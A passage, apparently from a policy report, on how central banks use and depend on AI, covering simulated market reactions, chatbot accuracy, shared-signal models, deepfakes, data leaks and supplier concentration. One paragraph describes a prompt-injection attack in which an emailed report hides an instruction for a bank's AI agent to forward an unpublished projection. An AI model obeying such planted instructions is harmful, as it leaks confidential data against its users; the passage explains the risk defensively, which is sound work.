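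Pre-testing tempts a central bank to choose whichever wording gets the best simulated reaction. Collodel suggests that a bank could measure how much disagreement each phrasing would cause before publishing, but adds that clarity may have to be balanced against other aims. If the committee is divided, a text that every simulated trader reads the same way misrepresents the committee's views. A speaker could likewise raise a speech's score on MILA's scale by deleting a dovish sentence, while being no more willing to raise rates. Investors would then expect rate increases that don't come, and give less weight to the next speech.

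The test results would also overstate how well the chosen draft performs. If staff tried ten equally clear versions, noise alone would make the best one score about 1.5 standard errors above the average. Staff can avoid this by retesting the chosen draft with fresh replies. They can prevent the larger problem by writing down what the committee wants to convey before they see any simulated reaction, and using the test only to find sentences that readers misunderstand.

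Translation can also change the strength of a signal. French economic writing commonly renders "inflation is expected to fall" as *l'inflation devrait baisser*, but *devrait* can also mean "should". If the ECB changed "is expected to" to "should" in English, investors would notice, but the French version might stay the same. Staff could use an LLM to score the strength of each sentence in every language version and send any mismatch to a human translator. The LLM is likely to be less accurate in languages with less training text, so it would raise more false alarms in Estonian than in French.

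### Reaching people who don't read the statements

The best argument for using LLMs in communication is that they could help central banks reach people who never read policy statements. Traders will study any text that might move prices, but a family choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage has little reason to work out what "policy accommodation" means. With an LLM, staff could produce short versions for borrowers, small firms and schools in several languages on the day of the decision, and spend their own time checking them.

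Investors would still have the official text, so a weak sentence in the borrowers' version is unlikely to move bond yields. Plainer official statements might also help markets. Collodel cites earlier research finding that British government bond yields were more volatile after Bank of England announcements that were harder to read.

The Bank of Italy's test gives some support for this use, but it measured the opinions of people who had been given a text to read. A plainer version on the central bank's website may reach only the people who already visit it, because most households hear about interest rates from the news, their bank or their friends.

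A central bank could test whether plain summaries of its announcements affect households' inflation expectations by sending one to a random half of a household survey panel, through a channel they already use, and asking both halves a month later what inflation they expect. If the answers don't differ, the problem is that households aren't paying attention, rather than that the language is difficult. Staff would still have to check the summaries carefully, because few of these readers will compare them with the original announcements.

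## Managing expectations when markets and households also use AI

Central bank staff can check a summary they publish, but not the summaries that other people's software makes of the same announcement. A borrower may ask a chatbot whether to fix a mortgage rate and never open the central bank's website. A trading program may score the policy statement and place an order before anyone has read the first paragraph. The central bank has to manage expectations through software that it didn't choose and hasn't tested.

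### How accurate chatbots' answers are

Public tests of chatbots on inflation and interest rates are scarce, but a small British test of another economic figure shows what can go wrong. In June 2025 Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the UK's GDP growth in each quarter of 1973. These are some of the answers in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025):

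| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first try | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second try | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Perplexity gave a different answer on every run, and ChatGPT refused to answer when asked again. Revisions may explain some of the smaller errors, because the statistics office had changed two of the four figures since 2018 and still had a page with different numbers. A single question about an obscure year is also weak evidence, and chatbots have improved a great deal in the eighteen months since.

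For current figures, the more likely problem is an outdated answer. A chatbot that relies on training text from before the Fed's September increase, without searching the web, would still give a policy rate of 3.5–3.75%. Alam and colleagues found the same problem in ChatGPT's inflation forecasts. Misunderstandings are harder to catch. A user who takes "inflation fell to 2.5%" to mean that prices fell will be puzzled by supermarket prices and may trust the central bank less.

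A central bank could monitor chatbots' answers about its policy by putting the same questions to the most popular ones after each decision. It would need to ask each question many times, since thirty correct answers out of thirty only rule out an error rate above about 10%. It could also make the right figures easier for software to find. StatGPT, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) developed with the software company EPAM, turns a user's question into a query to an official database, and a language model then answers using the figures returned. In mid-2025 its demonstrations covered international organisations' data, but not yet Britain's own.

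### Do AI explanations change what households expect?

A chatbot that correctly explains a rate increase will often contradict what the user already believes. *Monetary Policy According to Households*, a survey of more than 25,000 Americans, found that people expect higher interest rates to raise inflation as well as borrowing costs, whereas central banks raise rates to lower inflation.

If a chatbot corrects households' mistaken beliefs about how rate increases affect inflation, their spending may respond in ways the central bank doesn't expect. Textbooks predict that people who expect higher inflation will buy sooner, before prices rise. The University of Texas' *What households think monetary policy does* (2026) reports an experiment that gave households different facts about wages, prices and interest rates and tracked how their plans changed. Households that expected higher inflation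 planned to spend less. Someone who learns that a rate increase lowers inflation may therefore cut spending by less than someone who keeps the mistaken belief. The correction could still help the central bank by moderating pay demands.

Intermediaries can also weaken a message. In a 2022 paper, Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber reported an experiment with nearly 20,000 Americans. People who read the Fed's own statement revised their inflation expectations about as much as those told only the inflation target. News articles about the same meeting had about half the effect. A chatbot could do better or worse than a news article, since it can answer follow-up questions but can also leave out the most important point.

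A registered trial, *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, should give more direct evidence. It involves about 3,000 Americans. A chatbot describes Fed chair Warsh as hawkish to some of them and as dovish to the others. Some have a single exchange with it, and the rest have a longer, structured conversation. The trial, due to end on 31 December 2026, can show whether the chatbot's slant changes expectations and whether a longer conversation strengthens the effect. Since everyone uses the chatbot, it can't show whether a chatbot changes expectations more than a printed paragraph does.

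A Japanese trial, *Real-Time Inflation Expectations*, gives households information about monetary policy and compares their revised expectations with those of AI respondents. The results will help economists judge simulated surveys, but the trial doesn't test AI as a source of explanations.

### How fast markets react to machine-read text

The fastest trading programs don't use language models. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports a record of 13.9 nanoseconds for reacting to market data, using specialised hardware. In a trading simulation, a language model with 14 billion parameters took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision. That is far too slow to compete with the fastest programs in reacting to price data, but much faster than a person can read a policy statement.

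The evidence that machines now read central bank texts well is indirect. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) examined US share prices after the release of Fed minutes. Since 2017, the move in the first 15 seconds has more often matched the direction of the move after 15 minutes. Before then, the two seemed unrelated. The IMF links the change to language models, but the models available in 2017 could hardly have interpreted Fed minutes. Older programs that search for key phrases may explain part of it. The result concerns only the direction of the first move, so it doesn't show that reactions have become larger.

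*Exstill* cites a 2023 study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which a language model's reading of news headlines matched the initial reaction of share prices on about 90% of days. Returns from trading on those readings shrank as more traders used such models. This is consistent with prices already reflecting what the models could read, which would also leave a central bank less time to correct a misreading.

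That gap is about half an hour at the ECB. *The practice and science of monetary policy communication* (Lane, 2026) reports that the ECB publishes its decision at 14:15 and its president starts to explain it at 14:45. The ECB measures the reaction to the decision by comparing market rates ten minutes before it with rates twenty minutes after. If machines misread the text at 14:15 and traders reversed the move by 14:20, this measure would miss the episode, and staff would need second-by-second prices to see it.

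How analysts interpret a monetary policy decision can matter as much as the decision. *What analysts hear and why it matters for monetary policy* (Ebener and McGregor, 2026) used GPT to score reports by analysts at large investment banks before and after each ECB decision. It removed the part of each change in tone that came from new views on inflation and growth, and treated the rest as a surprise in how analysts interpreted policy. When analysts heard a more hawkish message than they had expected, output, prices and employment in the euro area fell over the following years, by about as much as after an ordinary interest rate surprise. The study covered human analysts, but more of them now have AI assistants, and a fault shared by those assistants could have similar effects.

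### Why a shared error gets too much weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, explain how people can rely too heavily on a source that everyone shares. Suppose each investor chooses a forecast. Investors want their forecasts to be accurate, but also close to the others' forecasts, because other people's trades move prices. The strength of this second motive, *r*, ranges from 0 (no interest in matching others) to just below 1.

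Each investor sees a common signal, such as an AI summary of the policy statement, and a private one, such as sales figures from a client. The common signal has precision *a* and the private signal *b*, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of a signal's error. An investor who cared only about accuracy would give the common signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

An investor who also wants to match the others gives it more weight, because everyone has seen it and it therefore helps to predict what they will do. If *w* is the weight that everyone gives the common signal, the weight left for the private signal has to satisfy

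$$1-w=(1-rw)\,\frac{b}{a+b}$$

which gives

$$w=\frac{a}{a+b(1-r)}$$

Suppose both signals are equally precise, so *a* = *b* = 1. Inflation will be 2%, but the AI summary exaggerates one paragraph and suggests 3%. The private signals are right on average. The last column is the expected squared error of one investor's forecast.

| Motive to match others (*r*) | Weight on the common signal | Average forecast | Expected squared error |
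|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.67% | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 2.83% | 0.72 |

The summary is no more accurate in the last row than in the first, yet its error moves the average forecast by 0.83 points instead of 0.50. A mistake in the shared summary doesn't cancel out across many investors the way errors in their private signals do.

Bond traders probably have a strong motive to match others, while households have a weak one. Firms are in between, since a shop loses customers if it raises prices and its competitors don't. A flaw in a chatbot that only households use would therefore distort expectations less than the same flaw in a tool that traders share.

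### When a shared summary still helps

Svensson (2006) argued that the Morris and Shin model mostly supports central bank transparency, although many readers had taken it as an argument against transparency. In the example, the expected squared error would be 1.00 without a common signal and is 0.72 with one, even when *r* is 0.8. People are therefore better off having the signal, although they rely on it too much.

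More precise public information does harm in the model only if the public signal's precision is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) times that of the private signal, according to a thesis presentation by Mishin. This multiple is at most 1/8, when *r* is 0.75. Central bank statements are rarely that much less precise than what people know privately. In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong called the comment an important contribution to a debate about how much the effect matters in practice.

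Svensson's argument applies to an AI summary if the summary is reasonably accurate and people use it alongside other sources. Most households have few other sources on monetary policy and little reason to match other people's forecasts, so almost any decent summary should help them.

The case is weaker for a very imprecise summary. If its precision is a quarter of the private signal's and *r* is 0.8, investors still give it a weight of 0.56. Their expected squared error is 1.43, higher than it would be with no summary.

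It also changes when a summary replaces a better source. Suppose the official statement has a precision of 4 and the summary a precision of 1, while *r* is 0.5 and *b* is 1. If an investor relies on the summary instead of the statement, their expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.56. Investors can also weaken their private signal by letting AI do their research. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.25 and they still rely on the summary, the error rises from 0.56 to 0.84. In the model, then, a central bank has good reason to make AI summaries of its statements more accurate and no reason to publish less.

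One objection to Svensson is that a central bank can act on what it knows as well as announce it. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, add policy actions to the model and find that the case against public information becomes much stronger. If the bank has already offset a shock by changing its rate, people gain less from hearing about the shock. This result matters less in practice because a rate change takes a year or two to work fully, and the public has to plan in the meantime.

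### Do users of the same models behave alike?

The shared error would shrink if people used different models whose mistakes cancelled out. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the errors are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, averaging even a very large number of models would remove only about a tenth of the typical error. Trabelsi's *Welfare fragmented information effects* finds that splitting public information into separate pieces can make people rely on it less, but involves trade-offs.

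The Bank of Italy's simulated economists made near-identical forecasts, which is the clearest sign that one model gives its users similar views. Real traders would add their own data and questions, so the answers they get would vary more.

Experiments on whether AI traders coordinate have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole conference in August, cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which programs that learn only by trial and error coordinated with each other more than language models did. The language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. The paper also cites work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on AI traders that learn to collude without communicating.

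Investors who interpret a policy statement the same way don't necessarily make the same trades. A hedge fund and a pension fund may both consider it hawkish, for example, but do different things with their bonds. The danger of a sudden sell-off is greatest when many investors have borrowed to hold the same position, because a single misreading could force them all to sell at once.

### When the bank reads its own echo

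The hall-of-mirrors problem that Warsh described also affects staff projections. ECB staff base their projections on the path of interest rates that market prices imply, which increasingly reflects how software interprets the ECB's statements. If a model classifies a neutral statement as hawkish, expected rates rise, and the next projection shows lower inflation because it assumes tighter policy. The committee may then conclude that inflation pressure has eased, although nothing in the economy has changed.

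The weights from the Morris and Shin example show how this misleads. Suppose the central bank signals that its rate will be 2% in a year, while investors' private information points to 3%. If investors give the bank's signal a weight of two thirds, the market price implies 2.33%. A bank that knows this weight can work out what investors' private information shows. The price is 0.33 percentage points above the bank's signal, and the private information has a weight of one third, so that information must point to 3%.

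Suppose the bank's signal is 2%, investors' own information points to 3%, and AI tools lead investors to raise the weight they put on the bank's signal from two thirds to five sixths. The market price then implies 2.17%. Staff who still assume a weight of two thirds would conclude that investors' information points to 2.5%, and staff who make no correction would think the market almost agrees with them. The market price therefore seems to confirm the bank's signal most strongly when the price contains the least independent information.

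Brunnermeier worries that central banks will no longer be able to make this correction because they won't understand how AI traders turn information into prices, while the traders' models will have learned from decades of central bank speeches and minutes. He says the paper is speculative and deals with extreme scenarios, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks. The IMF's result is also evidence against his concern, at least in normal times, since an erratic market should not have become better at getting the direction right in the first 15 seconds.

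Text data can mislead in the same way. Ebener and McGregor found that the tone of analysts' reports closely tracks the ECB's and often shifts first. An index built from such reports will partly reflect the ECB's own message. If 600 of 1,000 news articles are AI rewrites of the same press release, a sentiment index will count one opinion 600 times.

Staff can reduce the problem by removing near-identical articles and scoring text published in the days before an announcement separately from text published after it. They can also ask survey respondents where they got their information. A household's expectation of lower inflation is better evidence when the household has noticed cheaper groceries than when it is repeating a chatbot's account of the central bank's forecast.

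### Bernanke and Woodford on following private forecasts

Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined a related problem in a 1997 paper, *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*. Some economists had suggested that a central bank could adjust its rate until private inflation forecasts matched the target. Bernanke and Woodford pointed out that if this worked, private forecasts would always equal the target, so they would contain no information about new shocks for the bank to react to. Forecasters would also have little reason to pay for research.

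Suppose, for simplicity, that raising the policy rate by one point lowers inflation by one point, and that the target is 2%. A shock that only private forecasters can see would add one point to inflation. The central bank raises its rate by *k* points for every point by which the private forecast exceeds 2%, and forecasters know this. The forecast then settles at 2 + 1/(1 + *k*).

| Bank's response (*k*) | Private forecast | Rate increase | Extra rate change if the forecast is wrong by 0.1 |
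|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 9 | 2.1% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

When the bank reacts more strongly, the sign of trouble in the forecast is smaller, and a small forecast error moves the policy rate more. In the last row, an error of 0.1 moves the rate as much as the shock does.

Forecasters who ignored the bank's reaction would publish 3% in every row and reveal the whole shock. AI tools that help forecasters predict that reaction would therefore make their forecasts more accurate but less informative about the shock. If many forecasters rely on the same model, they may also share an error of 0.1, which averaging across the survey won't remove.

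Bernanke and Woodford showed that a rule tying policy mechanically to private forecasts can let expectations drift simply because people expect them to. They concluded that private forecasts are a useful input, but that a central bank needs its own model of the economy. No central bank follows such a rule, but the argument applies in part to any that uses AI to condense market data, surveys and news into one number and then relies heavily on that number in its decisions.

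### One message for people and machines

Brunnermeier suggests that a central bank could hold two press conferences, one that tells people a simple story and one that gives machines training data, but expects this to help only partly. A serious drawback is that traders would compare the two versions and bet on any difference. A bank can avoid this by publishing one statement with a data file containing the new rate, the vote and the projections. Software then doesn't have to extract these from the prose, and people and machines get the same facts.

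AI also makes deliberate vagueness harder. Central banks have sometimes left it unclear whether they would rescue a troubled market, to discourage investors from taking risks at public expense. Brunnermeier argues that models will infer any hidden rule from past behaviour, leaving central banks to choose between simple, strict rules and genuine randomness within announced limits. They could also bypass markets, for example by trading bonds directly to set long-term rates. Ann Saphir, who reported on the talk, notes that Warsh and many other central bankers would prefer to avoid direct intervention and larger balance sheets. These measures would have major drawbacks for the public, and the evidence so far doesn't justify them.

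### Fabricated statements by governors

Central banks also have to deal with AI-generated imitations of their governors, known as deepfakes. In February 2024 the National Bank of Romania warned of one in which its governor, Mugur Isărescu, appeared to recommend an investment. On 19 November 2024 the Reserve Bank of India said that fake videos of its then governor, Shaktikanta Das, were promoting investment schemes on social media, and told the public that it never gives investment advice.

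In both cases the scammers wanted people's savings and did not try to move interest rates. A forged hint about a rate decision could do more damage. False news has moved markets before, even without deepfakes, when hackers took over trusted accounts. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by almost 1% and recovered within minutes. In January 2024 an intruder took over the X account of the US securities regulator and falsely announced that it had approved a new kind of Bitcoin fund. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

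Real footage can cause trouble too, because a central bank can't flatly deny a video that is even partly real. In January 2023 Jerome Powell, then Fed chair, spoke by video with Russian pranksters posing as Ukraine's president. Russian television later showed clips in which Powell discussed the risk of recession. The Fed confirmed that the conversation took place, but said that the video appeared to be edited and that it couldn't vouch for its accuracy.

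Central banks usually respond to a fake with a public warning, often adding that the governor never recommends investments. People can use that rule to reject the next fake even if it looks real. Central banks could use similar rules for policy. The Fed and the ECB have quiet periods before each meeting, when policymakers don't comment on monetary policy, so any new video about rates that appears then is suspect. Staff can also publish every speech on the bank's website as it is delivered, which gives traders and journalists one place to check a clip.

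A central bank can digitally sign its videos to show where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. Social media platforms often strip these signatures, so a missing one doesn't prove that a clip is fake, and most viewers won't look for one. Signatures would help trading firms most, because they can program their software to ignore any policy news that it can't trace to the bank. Savers are better protected if platforms remove fraudulent advertisements quickly, which a central bank can request but usually can't order.

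## Confidential data and dependence on suppliers

A genuine leak is worth more to traders than a forged announcement because the leak turns out to be right, while the forgery moves markets only until the central bank denies it. In January 2004, for example, a change of wording in the Fed's statement raised the two-year yield by 0.20 percentage points, which lowered the value of a two-year bond by roughly 0.4%. A trader who had read the statement in advance and bet $1 billion against such bonds would have made about $4 million.

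Even a few seconds' notice of what a central bank will say is valuable to traders. In December 2019 the Bank of England found that a supplier had misused a backup audio feed of its press conferences, which let some traders hear the governor several seconds before people watching the video.

Unpublished forecasts and committee briefings are sensitive because they hint at the next decision. A draft statement is very valuable the day before the announcement but loses almost all of that value by the day after. Other material, such as firms' survey answers and banks' returns, stays confidential for years, and firms that feared a leak might stop answering.

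Foreign governments want this information too. In July 2026 the Fed's inspector general reported that the Fed had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries" (Campbell 2026, *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*). That finding concerned how officials handled information, which was a problem for central banks long before AI, but AI tools add new ways for information to leak.

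### How an AI tool could leak a decision

An economist who asks a public chatbot to shorten a paragraph explaining why the committee will raise rates by half a point discloses the decision to the chatbot's supplier. The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), prepared by a group of central banks in the Americas, warns that a tool may store such prompts for training and later reveal their contents to other users. Such a leak could matter a great deal for confidential data about a single bank, but it is unlikely to matter for a rate decision, which the committee will usually have announced before the supplier trains its next model.

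Logs are the more immediate danger. Suppliers often keep copies of prompts for some weeks to detect abuse, and a dishonest employee or a hacker could read them. A court can also order a supplier to keep the copies for longer. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order didn't cover customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their text. If a central bank tested two drafts of a policy statement on simulated traders, running each draft 5,000 times, it could leave 10,000 copies of unpublished wording in a log.

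A system that retrieves passages from a central bank's own documents can reveal confidential information to staff who aren't authorized to see it. If its index includes draft projections and ignores the permissions on the original files, an employee in the facilities department could ask about next year's inflation and get the unpublished forecast. Before every search, the software has to check which documents the user may read. This check is impossible for information the model learned in training, because that information is spread through its parameters. The BIS therefore advises central banks to classify a model according to the most sensitive data used to train it.

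An AI agent adds a further risk because it can act. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider might email the bank a report with a hidden instruction to forward the latest projection to a certain address. The attack can work because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a text they are reading. This theft requires an agent that can read the forecast, read text from outsiders and send messages out of the bank. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft but makes the agent less useful.

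The US Senate has stricter rules. Its staff may use three chatbots, but not agents that can independently access internal drives, email or chats, according to Chen (2026) in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*.

Araujo and colleagues report that three quarters of the central banks in the BIS committee's late-2024 survey restricted AI tools. Some block outside websites, and some allow confidential text only on separate systems without internet access. The BIS suggests analysing network traffic to find tools that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. This won't detect an economist using a chatbot on a personal phone, so a ban probably works better if staff have an approved tool that is nearly as good as the banned ones.

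### Four ways to run a language model

| Arrangement | Cost | Quality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Free or a small monthly fee | The newest models | The supplier receives the text, may store it and can change the model at any time |
| Private cloud contract | A fee per user or per request | Usually the same models | The contract limits storage and training, but the supplier still runs and retires the model |
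| Open-weight model on the bank's own machines | Little or no licence fee, but the bank pays for chips and staff | Depends on how large a model the bank can run | The text stays inside and the bank decides when to update |
| National supplier's model inside the bank | Development, document preparation, chips and upkeep | Depends on one supplier, which may know the national language better | The text stays inside, but the bank needs the supplier for new versions |

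An economist who uses a public chatbot to score published text, such as news articles, reveals very little confidential information.

Private contracts appear to be the most common choice for other work. The governor of the Bank of Korea, Rhee Chang-yong, said in January 2026 that most countries use services from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and concentrate on protecting their data. In the BIS committee's survey, 35% of central banks used outside cloud services in regular business, 39% only for testing, and 26% not at all. A contract can't remove every legal risk. A 2018 law, for example, allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad.

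The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. A model's size determines much of the cost of running it. A model with 70 billion parameters, such as Llama-3 70B, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at eight bits and 35 at four. A common type of AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the 16-bit version needs two chips, while either compressed version fits on one. The hardware savings from compression may not be worthwhile, as the BIS's test of a four-bit version showed. Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters, needs roughly 13 such chips even at eight bits.

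Central banks in the survey said they chose open models partly because they were cost-effective. Whether open models save money depends on how much a bank uses them. If the machines and the people who run them cost $300,000 a year and a cloud supplier charges two cents a request, the bank's own machines are cheaper only above 15 million requests a year, or 60,000 every working day. Testing two drafts 5,000 times each before each of eight meetings a year takes 80,000 requests, which would cost $1,600 in the cloud, so the reason to buy machines for work on that scale is confidentiality.

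Open-weight models have become much better. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC article, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on some benchmarks in July 2026. A Chinese model running on machines with no outside connection can't send data to China, but staff would still need to test it for slanted answers, such as about the Chinese economy.

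### The Bank of Korea's own system

*"Compare with Past Policies" on Tablets from Anywhere* (Asia Business Daily) reports that the Bank of Korea's security requirements kept it from using commercial generative AI. In January 2026 the bank launched Bank of Korea Intelligence (BOKI), which it had spent 18 months developing with the Korean internet company Naver. According to *BOK teams up with Naver* (Korea Times, 2026), Naver supplied its language model, HyperCLOVA X, and the cloud infrastructure, while the central bank standardized more than 1.4 million documents. BOKI helps staff with research, compliance guidelines, document summaries, data analysis and translation.

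Digital Today reports that Naver designed the Bank of Korea's AI system so that both training and everyday use take place on a closed network inside the bank. Officials call it the first in-house AI model at any central bank, according to The Star's *BoK becomes first central bank to use in-house AI* (2026). A closed network keeps documents from outsiders but doesn't determine which employees may see which ones. For its wider network, the bank planned to divide systems by security level and give each user only the permissions they need.

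The Bank of Korea's digital innovation chief, Jungphil Park, expects BOKI to pay for itself within five years, according to Central Banking's *Inside the BoK's homegrown AI system, Boki*. That implies average yearly savings of at least a fifth of the total cost. The estimate comes from the person responsible for the project, and the calculation should include several upgrades because language models become outdated quickly. The service also started late, in January, after Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea Specialized AI to Be Introduced in Second Half* had given October as the target. The Korea Times' account of the launch has no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't judge how much quality, if any, the bank gave up for control.

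Few central banks could copy this arrangement, because few countries have a company that trains large models. The bank also depends on Naver to improve BOKI, although it could probably keep running the installed version if Naver stopped developing the model.

### When the supplier changes the model

If a supplier withdraws an LLM, central bank staff can no longer rerun the nowcasts it helped produce. In November, for example, they couldn't rerun a March nowcast with a different oil price to see why it had been far too low. The American company Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 from its own service in October 2025, the same year that Fed economists published their study of what the model had memorized.

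Suppliers usually offer dated model versions that stay the same until they are retired, and a bank should use those instead of a general name that always points to the newest model. When a model is replaced, staff can re-check the labels behind a text-based index and rescore earlier months with the new model. They can't rebuild a forecasting record that way, because the new model's training text may include the outcomes being forecast.

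With an open-weight model, a central bank can keep the model file, software version, settings and random seed, and repeat an old run almost exactly. Storing a 140-gigabyte model file costs very little. The Bundesbank would give up this advantage if it moved MILA, its tool for scoring the tone of speeches, to GPT-5 as planned. An outside company would then also process any speech that staff checked before publication, although a contract could limit what the company kept.

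### A few firms serve most institutions

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has the best figures on supplier concentration. Of the 615 organisations that answered its question about suppliers, 423 (69%) used models from OpenAI. The share was 76% among financial firms and 48% among central banks and other financial authorities. Google was second overall with 47%, followed by Anthropic with 32%.

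The survey covers the financial sector, its technology suppliers and its authorities, not monetary policy teams alone. The 130 authorities include regulators with no role in setting interest rates, and most of the uses the authorities reported were in supervision, such as detecting market misconduct. About a quarter of the authorities used no such model.

Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* says that 69% "rely on" OpenAI, which overstates what the data show. Respondents could name several suppliers, so a bank that uses OpenAI only for translation and Google for everything else counts towards both. The survey also took place between October 2025 and January 2026, and market shares change quickly.

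*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), an ECB paper, examines what this concentration means for financial firms. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper finds that firms that use a common technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. If a central bank had the same supplier, an outage that disrupted trading would also take away the tools its staff use to read the news and analyse the market reaction.

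Using two model suppliers helps only if their systems are separate. The Cambridge survey found that three cloud companies serve more than 80% of the financial industry. If the two models run in the same company's data centres, one failure there could stop both.

### When a government cuts off access

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could prevent military suppliers from working with it (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026).

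The effects were quick. Reuters (2026) reported on 2 March that the Treasury and the federal housing agency were ending all use of Anthropic's products. The government technology news site FedScoop found that agencies would have to change or retire tools for tasks from coding to workflow automation, and that some had already switched suppliers.

The legal position then changed several times. On 26 March a federal court in California paused the president's order, and the government's purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026). FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a judge there found the government's actions "illegal and baseless". Four weeks later an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026). The two rulings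 concern separate designations under different laws. An agency planning its 2026 software budget could not have known from one quarter to the next whether it would be allowed to use Claude.

In June, Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its newest models, after the government issued a separate export control directive. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government cited the risk that users could get around the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered minimal. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, but the shutdown spanned the Fed's meeting of 16 and 17 June. A central bank that used Fable 5 to prepare a decision that week would have needed a substitute at once.

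None of the agencies that Reuters named sets monetary policy. The Fed had trouble obtaining an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, but *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* doesn't attribute this to the designation. The Fed wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in its computer systems, but lacked access for at least three months after Anthropic gave the model to selected banks and other institutions in April. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh told the Senate in July.

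Central banks outside the United States have even less influence over such decisions. Stan (2026), in *Lagarde: Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off*, reports that the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5%, and that ECB president Christine Lagarde sees this gap as a bargaining chip against Europe.

A downloaded model would keep working if a foreign government blocked exports. It offers less protection against the bank's own government, because the February order banned the use of Anthropic's technology as well as its purchase. A government that wanted lower interest rates could also threaten to cut off a central bank's AI tools. The threat would have little effect as long as the committee can make its decision without them.

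At present, the ECB's forest-based inflation model can run on an ordinary computer with free software, so no AI company can withdraw it. Central banks depend on suppliers mainly for the language models that read text and help with drafting. A bank can measure this dependence by having staff prepare one forecast round a year with a substitute model on different infrastructure. If the briefing arrives two days late or the text index jumps, the bank still has time to find a better substitute before a real interruption.

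## Who answers for a decision that AI helped to shape

In most democracies, elected politicians set the central bank's goal and leave the choice of interest rate to officials whom voters can't remove. The main reason is that a rate cut raises spending and jobs fairly soon and inflation later, so a government facing an election would be tempted to cut too far. The St. Louis Fed's *Independence, Accountability, and the Federal Reserve System* (2020) makes this point about American politicians, whose terms last two years in the House of Representatives and six in the Senate.

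In return for independence, central bankers owe the public reasons for their decisions. The ECB's *Accountability* page calls this the "necessary counterpart" to independence. Another ECB article describes the duty as a mix of transparency, explanation and justification to elected representatives. Reasons matter especially at the ECB because its mandate is harder to change. Congress and the British Parliament can change their central banks' mandates by ordinary law, but changing the ECB's usually takes a treaty amendment that every EU country has to ratify.

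### How three central banks explain themselves

| | ECB | Fed | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Individual votes stay secret | Each member's vote, with a brief explanation of any dissent | Each member's vote and reasons |
| Record of the discussion | Account after four weeks, without names | Minutes after three weeks, without names; transcripts after five years | Minutes the day after the meeting ends |
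| Forecast | Staff projections every quarter | Members' own projections every quarter; the staff forecast after five years | The committee's own forecast every quarter |
| Questions from politicians | Quarterly hearings and published replies to written questions | Testimony at least twice a year | Hearings, and yearly written reports by members |

Rate-setters at the Bank of England answer individually for their votes. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) records a 5–4 vote to keep the rate at 3.75%. At a House of Commons hearing, the chair asked one member, Professor Taylor, about persistently voting for cuts, and another member explained a position by referring to "my paragraph in the minutes". A member who had relied on an AI forecast would have to defend it in the same way.

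AI would enter forecasting at different points at the Bank of England and the Fed. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, explains that the Bank's committee approves the forecast, so its members answer for whatever is in it. At the Fed, the staff forecast stays confidential for five years. If an AI model influenced the one for the December 2026 meeting, outsiders might not find out until early 2032.

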